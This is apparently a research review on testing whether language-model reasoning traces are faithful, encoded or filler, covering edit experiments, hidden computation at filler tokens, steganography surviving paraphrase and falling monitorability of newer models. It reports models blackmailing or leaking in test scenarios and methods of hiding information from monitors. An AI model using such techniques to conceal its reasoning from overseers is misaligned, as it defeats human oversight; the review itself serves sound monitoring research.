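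Deleting one step at a time has the opposite weakness, because it usually removes too little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps, replaced them with filler of the same length, or had another model reword them. The three edits had very similar effects on the answers, which the paper attributes to redundancy, because the model can usually recover what it needs from other steps. If deleting one "vantage" doesn't change the answer, the word may still have a function that its other occurrences also serve, so deleting all the odd words together is a better test.

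### Filler and borrowed traces

Replacing a trace with filler keeps the number of steps but removes the content. Lanham and colleagues tried rows of dots of many lengths, up to that of the longest trace for each question, and found no gain in accuracy over having no trace. Some later models do gain from filler, for reasons discussed in the next section. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about sound. Their answers moved further from the originals as dummy Latin text replaced more of the trace, but paraphrasing the trace hardly changed them.

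Some filler tests don't control for length. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire trace with a single "...", because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. This avoids a long, strange row of dots, but it also removes nearly all the extra computation steps. If the answer changes, the cause could be the loss of the trace's content or the loss of those steps.

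A trace from another problem keeps the length and reads like normal reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine this swap with paraphrasing and removal of the trace, because the three results together distinguish cases that any one of them would confuse:

| How the model uses its trace | No trace | Paraphrase | Trace from another problem |
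|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | Drop | Little change | Drop |
| Encoded reasoning | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Computation during the tokens, with none of it written in them | Drop | Little change | Little change |
| Reasoning written after the answer is fixed | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

They measure the probability p that the model gives its original answer, which can register an effect too small to change the answer itself. For removal and swapping, the score is

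(log p_original − log p_edited) / −(log p_original + log p_edited)

The score is 0 if the edit changes nothing and approaches 1 as the probability after the edit approaches zero. The paraphrase score has the opposite sign. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.91, but a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 scores 0.82 even though the model is still almost certain of its answer. The raw probabilities should therefore appear beside the score.

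To check the method, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained copies of a small reasoning model to show each fault. As training went on, each test detected its intended fault, though the paraphrase signal weakened later in training on one of the three tasks. This was easier than a real investigation because the prompts for the encoded model spelled out its code, and the researchers could compare each copy with the same model before training. Someone with a strange trace from a finished model usually has neither the code nor an earlier version of the model for comparison.

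### Shuffling and false answers

Chen and colleagues also shuffled finished traces and forced an answer. These are the AIME results, in per cent correct:

| | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |

Their results on programming problems contradict their conclusion that order hardly matters above the level of the word. They say that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point across all models and subjects, but it lowered OLMo's score there by 9.6 points and GPT-OSS's by 6.9. Shuffling words took OLMo's score from 56% to almost zero. Shuffling hurts more on programming problems than in maths because a program has to be put together in order, while a maths answer is a single number that the model can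 find in jumbled text.

In one of their controls, replacing each word with one drawn at random, according to how often words occur in the trace, lowered AIME accuracy to between 0% and 3%. This is puzzling because, if the draws came from the same trace, an answer that appears seven times would almost always still appear, and accuracy should be similar to that of the word shuffle. Perhaps the frequencies came from many pooled traces.

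The experiment shuffles a finished trace, so it shows how a model reads out a result, not how it reached that result. A model could give the same answer from a shuffled trace even if it needed every step in order while writing the original.

Planted false answers raise a similar difficulty. GPT-OSS still scored 91.3% when "Thus answer: 123." was added three times as often as the real answer. The model was therefore not just choosing the most frequent answer, but a false sentence is easy to reject when it contradicts everything around it. Lanham and colleagues' test is stricter because it puts the mistake inside the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. In a question about what share of a population owns at least four televisions, they changed "24%" to "20%". The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer was 7.2%.

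### What a paraphrase can miss

When Lanham and colleagues reworded traces, accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every test. Two precautions make this result more convincing. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, so it could not add its own solution. It also reworded only the beginning of the trace, because a complete paraphrase would have included the answer, and the original model then wrote the rest.

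Paraphrasing does more damage in current reasoning models. Of the seven edits von Recum and colleagues tried, it reduced accuracy most consistently, though mostly by small amounts. They attribute the loss to a change in tone. About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with 7% in the paraphrased parts. The models continued in the more confident style afterwards, and seven of the nine produced shorter traces. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase recovered about three points on the logic problems. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore does not show that the model was using a code, because the paraphrase may have made the model check its work less.

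Even if accuracy survives paraphrasing, a code in the wording could still be contributing to it. To measure how much hidden information paraphrasing leaves intact, Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, hid messages in ordinary-looking answers, had GPT-3.5 reword the answers, and tried to recover the messages. On average, fewer than 3 bits survived per kilobyte (roughly a thousand characters of English), which is less than the 3.3 bits needed to encode one decimal digit.

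That is very little in a short answer, but at this rate a trace of 30,000 characters could keep about 90 bits, enough for five five-digit numbers. The figure covers only the codes the researchers tried, on general instructions and maths questions, with a paraphraser that saw the question and a penalty for suspicious text. They warn that more capable models might find codes that human designers would not. The measurement also depends on the text having an ordinary meaning to preserve, so it is weak evidence about a trace that reads as gibberish from the start.

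### When the edit itself does the damage

In all these tests, accuracy can fall simply because an edited trace is unlike anything the model saw in training, even if the missing tokens carried no information. Replacing a trace with a thousand dots, for example, removes its content but also gives the model an unfamiliar input. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is why filler slightly lowered accuracy on two of their tests. Liu and colleagues make the same point about models trained heavily on one style of trace, which may appear to depend on their traces more than they do.

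Changing the format of a model's reasoning can lower accuracy even when the wording is left alone. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a study of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentions an attempt to reword each paragraph of the model's reasoning as it wrote. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, with no rewording, lowered accuracy on a maths benchmark by 7%. A researcher who compared only normal and reworded traces could have mistaken that loss for evidence that the reasoning was encoded.

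Unreadable traces make the problem worse because wording that looks strange to a person may be normal for the model. OpenAI's o3 produced "disclaim" and "vantage" many times in training, so replacing them with clear English could make a trace easier for us to read but less like the traces o3 produced in training.

A model might ignore a planted sentence but act on the same thought in its own words, so inserting unfamiliar text can also hide dependence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models playing a company's AI assistant, in scenarios where the models might blackmail an employee or leak information. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect on what the models finally did. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had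 much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the behaviour entirely. In the blackmail scenario, the sentences from outside made no difference to the next few lines about a quarter of the time, compared with 11% for the model's own.

### Controls

The simplest control is a sham edit, which repeats the whole procedure except the change being tested. If the real edit splits the trace into blocks, the sham edit splits it the same way and puts the original text back. Any loss after the sham edit comes from the procedure.

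A second control is to make matched edits to readable traces from the same model, on questions of similar difficulty. Suppose, again for illustration, that deleting a tenth of the words lowers the score by 4 points in readable traces, while deleting the odd words, also a tenth of the text, lowers it by 15 points in unreadable ones. General damage then explains roughly 4 of the 15 points, leaving 11 to account for. The same comparison can be made within a single trace by deleting an equal number of ordinary words, excluding numbers, which the model may need.

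In the Claude study, researchers trained a smaller model on traces with some of the words removed. Removing 20% of the words hurt performance much more than removing 5%, but the effect did not differ significantly between the original traces and paraphrases of them. If performance had depended heavily on a fragile code in the originals, removing words from them should have hurt more.

Resampling uses only tokens that the model generates itself. Macar and colleagues cut the trace at a chosen sentence, let the model continue many times, and kept the continuations that had the meaning they wanted. To apply this to an unreadable trace, one could cut just before the odd passage and compare accuracy between continuations with and without odd words. This comparison is imperfect because continuations with odd words may differ in other ways, and the model may express the same content later in the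 trace.

Researchers who can train the model can also make the edited text familiar to it. In the main experiment of the Claude study, researchers had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces, then trained the base version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason in the paraphrased style. Its accuracy was very close to that of a copy trained on the original traces. Training on empty traces, or on counting from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results, so the content of the traces mattered.

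This is good evidence against a code in the wording of those traces, though it does not rule one out. A paraphraser that always turns numbered lists into bullet points would preserve any signal that depended on where the lists were, and the newly trained model could learn to use it. A reply under the study estimates that if the paraphrases broke at least a fifth of any such code, the code could account for at most roughly 7 points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 for reasoning as a whole. The traces were also already readable before paraphrasing, so the result cannot be assumed to extend to a model like o3.

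Edits are most convincing when they let researchers predict a particular wrong answer. When Zhu, Wang and Sui changed a carry digit, their model gave exactly the product that the false carry implied. Confusing the model might also have produced a wrong answer, but there would be no reason to expect that one.

Such an edit normally requires knowing what the token stands for, but swapping passages between traces can sometimes avoid this. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) used GPT-4 to write altered questions and reasoning, and separated a question's effect through the trace from its direct effect on the answer. The equivalent for an unreadable trace is to take two versions of a problem that differ in one number and have different answers, and move the unreadable passage from one trace into the other. Both passages are the model's own and equally strange. If the answer shifts towards that of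 the problem the passage came from, and a passage from a third version shifts it towards the third answer, the passages carry information specific to their problems.

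## When extra tokens help although they say nothing

Some models answer more questions correctly when a row of dots comes before the answer, even though the dots are the same for every question and so contain no information about any particular question. The gain comes from computation the model does at the dots' positions, none of which appears in the text.

### What happens at a dot

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and ten dots follow before the model has to answer. The model runs all its layers at each dot, as it does for any token. Attention lets each dot's position copy information from the question, so the model might look up tungsten's number, 74, at one dot and carbon's, 6, at another. At the answer position it can then copy both numbers and add them. Without the dots, it has to fit both lookups and the addition into the few positions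 at the end of the prompt.

The 74 exists only in the activations at one of the dots. The model could recompute it from the question and the dots, so the tokens are still the state, but the only information the dots add is how many of them there are.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, traced this route in DeepSeek V3, a large open model. Without dots, up to 15.8% of the attention at the answer position went to the question. Adding dots between the question and the answer reduced that share to 3–4% at the same layer, while the dots received 13% when there were ten and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots' positions drew on the question and on earlier dots.

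### Wider, but no deeper

Extra dots let a model do more computations in parallel, but not more in sequence, because they don't add layers. To start a new pass through its layers with an intermediate result such as 74, the model has to write "74" as a token. Generating the dots one at a time doesn't help, because the model still writes only a dot at each step.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines on-off signals into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the output of the one before. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input gets, and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits may use gates that test whether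 more than half their inputs are on. AC⁰ is the smaller class of problems that can be solved under the same limits without those gates.

A transformer that writes nothing before its answer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that this limit tightens to AC⁰ if the model stores each value in a fixed number of bits. They also proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain adds little if its length grows only logarithmically with the input's, but that one whose length grows linearly adds real sequential power.

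Adding dots, which theorists call padding, leaves the model inside TC⁰. The equivalent circuit gets larger but no deeper, and its size stays polynomial in the input length if the number of dots is polynomial too. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that padded transformers with an idealised kind of attention can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends these results to other choices of precision, width and attention.

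He and colleagues' models fell to chance at combining a long list of rearrangements once their written results were erased. This task is a standard example of a problem that researchers believe lies outside TC⁰, so adding dots should not enable a model to solve it. But these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. On a short question, a model with 60 layers can carry out a fair number of steps in a row before it runs out of layers.

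### Small models that had to be taught

Lanham et al. (2023) found that filler dots didn't help their model, and Sachan (2023) reported a similar result for other models of the time in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*. Filler can't provide information about the task, but it does give the model extra computation. A commenter under Sachan's post considered only the information, and so expected filler to be neutral or harmful.

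Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether transformers are unable to use dots or had just never learned to. They trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on the 3SUM puzzle. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three add up to 10 in both places.

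The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, but the model can split the search across the dots, so a longer list needs more dots but not more layers. At each dot, the model can add one pair of entries in one layer and, in the next, look for a third entry that cancels their sum. At the answer position, it checks whether it found such an entry at any dot.

With lists of six, the model could learn the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, it scored 100% with dots. Without them it scored 66%, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. Pfau and colleagues then took a model trained with 184 filler tokens, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer of the tokens. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of tokens and reached 98% when the layer used 60% of them, so the frozen layers had been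 computing something useful at those positions.

In a second task, the model had to count how many pairs in a list cancel out, after the digits had been changed by one of ten random shifts. The shift appeared only at the end of the input, so the model couldn't start on the problem while reading the list. The filler here was a repeat of the list. The model scored 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% with the repeated list and 95.1% with written working.

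Training models to use the dots was difficult. In the successful runs, half the training examples showed the sums of the pairs written out, which is the working that dots can replace. A model trained only on dots stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen, no better than without them. When the written examples used more natural reasoning, with each step depending on the last, eight out of nine runs failed to carry the skill over to dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but expected that to change if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and examples of suitable working.

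Goyal and colleagues, whose work Brauer and colleagues cite, built the extra positions into training with a special "pause" token. Models that had the token from the start of pretraining did better on a range of benchmarks, but adding it only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

### Large models that nobody taught

By late 2025, some newer models could answer more maths problems correctly when given extra tokens that added no information. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer immediately with only a number. Each prompt began with ten solved examples in the same format. Some prompts added "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to a chosen number, and others repeated the problem several times. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with no filler, 51.0% after counting to 300 and 51.2% when the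 prompt gave the problem five times. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. The first model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, released in early 2024, so the ability went unnoticed for well over a year.

The effect varied much more between models on generated arithmetic, with expressions of five to seven operations. These are percentages correct:

| | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 | Problem given ten times |
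|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

The improvement does not seem to come from encouragement in the prompt, which said the filler would "give you extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested other wordings with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, and they made no real difference. The model scored 50.4% without that sentence and 51.1% when the prompt described the filler as "distractor tokens". However, the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler may help with little else in them.

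Repeating the question probably works better than counting because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. The model processes the start of the question before it has seen the end, but every position in a second copy can draw on the whole question. Schoen noticed that reasoning models often copy out a question that is already in the prompt. These copies may help for the same reason, although Schoen took them as a sign that the models have tokens to spare. Nobody seems to have tested whether copies that a model makes while reasoning have this effect.

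DeepSeek V3 showed no significant gain in the table, but Brauer and colleagues found large gains in the same model on other tasks. Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when adding a number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, and from 61% to 70% when finding a given letter in the name of a city or chemical element. When adding two remembered facts, it improved only from 21% to 24%, while Kimi K2, another large open model, improved from 27% to 36%. Testing a model on one benchmark is therefore not enough to determine whether it can use filler.

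The largest gain came on small systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. A typical problem includes the equations ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the task is to find 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164.

This need not be a counterexample to the theory, because although each number depends on the one before, the chain is short enough to fit into one pass through the layers. Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate numbers in the activations at the dots, in the same order of depth as when the model answered at once, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. The model had spread its usual single pass over more positions. When it wrote out its working, each number appeared in the activations just before the position where the model wrote it. It isn't clear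 why a chain that already fits should benefit so much from extra positions. Perhaps the model carries out the same step at several of them, so that one failure matters less.

A model can also produce the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when given examples and told not to reason in words. On those attempts, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. A model that has learned to do this could fill a real trace with empty tokens and benefit from them.

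### How much models do with nothing written

Filler modestly increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt measured a problem's difficulty by how long Opus 4.5 estimated it would take a typical qualifier for AIME, an American math competition. Repeating the problem let models that could benefit from repetition solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long. Even with five repeats, Opus 4.5 solved only about half the problems estimated to take three to four minutes.

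A year later the limit was much higher. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes. The minutes are estimates of difficulty, and AISI's scale may not match Greenblatt's, but a nearly sevenfold jump is far larger than any gain filler has produced. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several changes that make models harder to oversee. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these changes came faster than expected.

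Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity. The base model is the result of the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and its perplexity measures how badly it predicts unseen text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of this relationship. The relationship makes sense because the model has to predict each token in a single run during the first stage, and it gets better at this by fitting more computation into the run. Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better in general, so unwritten reasoning is likely to keep improving even if nobody aims for it.

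An old baseline can therefore mislead anyone testing a trace. A problem that one model could solve only by writing a trace may take its successor a single step, and the successor's trace may then contribute nothing to the answer.

### Looped layers

Pachocki and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. One candidate is the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, in which the model runs some of its layers several times before it picks a token. Unlike adding dots, looping adds sequential steps. If a model with 60 layers runs the middle 20 three times, each token passes through 100 layers, though the developer stores weights for only 60.

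In September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the work, that OpenAI had built Astra this way. Hashim (2026) describes the reaction in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("neuralese" is researchers' name for reasoning in activations instead of text). Greenblatt thought that, if the report was right, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety" so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that Astra uses loops. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

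If the figure is right, Astra still depends on its tokens for long calculations. Doubling the depth can at most halve the number of intermediate results that a purely sequential calculation has to write down. The loop also finishes before the model picks its token. In Levy and colleagues' formula, M therefore gets deeper, but the token sequence is still all that has to persist. This argument would fail for a design that carried the loop's activations over to the next step, as Coconut does, but OpenAI says Astra is not a neuralese model.

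The reply is less reassuring about how much reasoning goes unwritten in practice. When answering immediately, GPT-4 got about one in ten of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems right. Astra, which is at most about twice as deep, solves 40-minute competition problems. Depth limits the number of sequential steps, but models can get much better at using the layers they have. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement comes from loops and how much from a better base model. In its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges "the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability".

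### Recognising filler in a strange trace

Filler can look like ordinary text. Dummy Latin helped Opus 4.5, so a run of "disclaim disclaim illusions" might help o3 in the same way, and so might fluent English about an unrelated topic. Pfau and colleagues warn that such text could describe reasoning unrelated to what the model is computing.

The tests in the previous section can show when extra tokens help regardless of their content. For example, a model might score 40% when it has to answer at once, 52% with its own trace, 51% with dots of the same length, and 52% with a trace from another problem. Nearly all of the gain would then come from the extra positions rather than the particular tokens. If the model had scored only 41% with dots, the trace would probably have held something it needed.

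"Probably" is necessary because of results like Gemini 3 Pro's. Counting to 100 cut its arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Someone who tried only counting would have concluded that this model can't use empty positions. It is safer to try several kinds of filler, including repeats of the question.

Two further checks are easy to run. The first varies the amount of filler. In both Greenblatt's and Brauer and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose smoothly with more filler, levelled off and eventually fell. By contrast, cutting a trace that holds intermediate results should hurt accuracy most where the cut removes a result the model still needs. The second check moves the filler in front of the question. The prompt is just as long and odd, but the model can't work on the question at the filler positions because attention can't reach later tokens.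 Brauer and colleagues saw no gain from filler placed there.

The kind of problem is also a clue to whether the tokens carry information. Filler can't replace a long sequential calculation, so if a model needs its strange trace to keep a running total through 300 steps, the total is almost certainly in the tokens. A commenter reported long runs of dots in GPT-5's traces. These are an obvious case to test, but only OpenAI has the access to do it.

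### What can still be decoded

No one can decode a pure filler trace from its text. The same fifty dots follow every question, including the one about tungsten, so they would look the same if the number were 26 instead of 74. Someone who has the question can work out 74 by solving the problem, but the trace doesn't help them. Odd words vary between traces and so can look like a code, but those differences have no bearing on the answer if the model does equally well with traces from other problems.

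The activations at the dots can be decoded, at least in open models. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every dot. This method converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict. On the problems with two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

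They then built a method that needs no knowledge of the right values. It collects the 50 strongest words and numbers from the dots and has another language model infer from them what the first one was computing. Among problems that the model being decoded had answered correctly, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model, with the better of two judge models.

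Some of that success came from the judge's own inferences. For DeepSeek V3 and two facts, the judge named both numbers 82% of the time. When the researchers replaced both numbers in the list with random ones, it still named the original numbers 39% of the time, presumably because it could infer 74 from a fragment of the word "tungsten". The equations provide clearer evidence because their meaningless variable names give the judge no clues. For the equations, the middle value was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, without using a judge.

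The researchers also showed that the model uses the information they found at the dots. In pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, they copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one problem, the donor, into the other. The donor's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In problems with two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 positions had very little effect.

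Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, and none of the models had an incentive to hide them. Their method can't detect computation in attention patterns, or in parts of the activations that don't correspond to any word. It also requires the model's weights, so a user who has only the text of a trace from GPT-6 Astra or Claude can establish that the tokens are filler but can't decode what the model computed while producing them.

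## How reliably models compute in codes other than plain language

When the answer depends on what a trace contains, the model has to correctly write each value and read it back, sometimes hundreds of times. An unfamiliar code can make both writing and reading harder.

### How errors add up

If a model handles each stored value correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ, which gives the earlier figures of 37% and 90% for 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same model to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. The answer is

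n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A private notation with 99% accuracy would look almost as good as plain English with 99.9% on a short test, but it could support only a tenth of the length.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, but the paper finds that neither is true of real models. Mistakes already in the text make further mistakes more likely. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly over long chains of steps even when each step is easy. Isolating each step from the others helped more than shortening the text the model had to read.

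Repetition can make an unreliable code reliable. Suppose a model reads each value three times and uses the majority result. If each reading is 99% accurate and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 97%. But if half the errors affect all three readings, for example because the model wrote the wrong token, the chance is only about 60%. The model can correct a wrongly written value by working it out again from earlier steps, but not by rereading it. A check that catches and fixes nine in ten of all errors would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%.

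In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), an LLM system computed MD5, a standard fingerprint of a piece of data, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. One wrong bit ruins the result, so at 99% accuracy per step the computation would succeed only 14% of the time. The system kept the state exactly right throughout, partly by sampling each basic arithmetic operation several times and taking the most common answer. MD5's intermediate values are long numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so state doesn't have to read like prose to be reliable. However, the numbers are written in familiar digits, and a private code may not use familiar symbols.

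### Mazes solved with irrelevant traces

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model read its trace correctly, because some models do well with traces that have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Semantics* with models they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

Their traces record the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal, and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. Each entry in the trace gives an action, a cell's coordinates and the two distances. The rules are exact, so a program can check every entry.

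The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and each learned from 500,000 mazes. Some saw only the solutions. Others saw the correct A* trace before each solution, or a trace from a different maze followed by the correct solution. The training mazes either had no loops (Wilson's algorithm) or had randomly placed walls. These are the percentages of test mazes solved, with 1,000 mazes of each type:

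| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | From other mazes | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

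Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as models trained on correct ones in almost every comparison. They also wrote irrelevant traces at test time, and the checking program found none of these valid.

Models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer after a wrong trace. On each model's own type of training maze, the Wilson model wrote an invalid trace before 2.3% of its correct solutions, and the random-walls model before 18.9%. In a separate test of a Wilson model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data, the share reached 48%. Reinforcement learning raised the random-walls model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with an invalid trace also rose, to 56.6%. Some invalid traces may have been nearly right, because one bad entry makes the whole trace invalid, and the most common first fault across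 all these models' answers, right and wrong, was usually a malformed entry.

The irrelevant traces probably worked as filler. The researchers paired them with mazes at random, so training didn't teach the models to write about the current maze, but the traces gave them thousands of extra positions at which to compute. The traces may also have taught the models how mazes work, such as which cells are neighbours. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it doesn't compare the traces with filler dots or edit them at test time.

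Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This makes sense if a model that can't distinguish relevant traces from irrelevant ones can't reliably use its trace or safely disregard it. They suggest treating trace tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely, whether or not they mean anything to a person.

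The results differ for a large pretrained model, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent with the others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences. Irrelevant traces raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3%, but so did training on solutions alone. The content of the traces mattered on depth-first mazes, where the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with irrelevant ones and 78.2% with none. When trained on correct traces, it produced a valid trace before every correct solution. On drunkard's-walk mazes, the model did best with no trace, solving 61.5%, compared with 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with irrelevant ones. Models can therefore learn to benefit from meaningless traces, but these results are not a reason to assume that large pretrained models usually do.

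### Traces people can follow and traces that train well

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar comparison on small pretrained models that answered questions about a passage. The traces named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. In the incorrect version, both were wrong, but the correct answer still followed.

The results varied by dataset. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.3% after training with no traces, 52.9% with correct traces and 63.9% with incorrect ones. On questions from users of the Bing search engine, the corresponding scores were 3.4%, 26.3% and 20.3%. The traces were only a few dozen words long, and many of the questions needed one or two facts from the passage. The model may have been able to answer the questions in the first dataset without a trace, which would explain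 why the trace's correctness made so little difference there.

Bhambri and colleagues then trained models on four kinds of trace: DeepSeek R1's full reasoning, summaries of it, explanations of it, and the short correct traces. For every model except Qwen3-8B, R1's full reasoning gave the highest accuracy. The short correct traces gave the lowest. But a hundred people, each of whom saw only one kind of trace, rated the short ones easier to follow, at about 4.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.39 for R1's. They also rated R1's traces much higher for mental effort and frustration.

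R1's traces train models better than two short sentences do, possibly because they contain far more working. They were hard to read mainly because they were long and meandering, not because they were in code. The study is good evidence that developers can't assume the easiest trace to read is the best one to train on, but it doesn't show that being hard to read helps.

### Ciphers

Researchers can use a cipher to change the encoding of a text without changing its content. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. All 25 shifts follow the same rule, but some are much more common online. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that people use rot-13, a shift of 13, to hide spoilers in forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in tutorials.

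*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) measured how often two older OpenAI models decoded each shift correctly:

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 50% or more |
| 1 and 3 | 0% | 50% or more |
| All others | 0% | Under 3% |

A person who can undo a shift of 3 can undo a shift of 2 just as easily, so the difficulty of the rule can't explain these results. How often each shift appears in web text explains most of the pattern. However, GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the text the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

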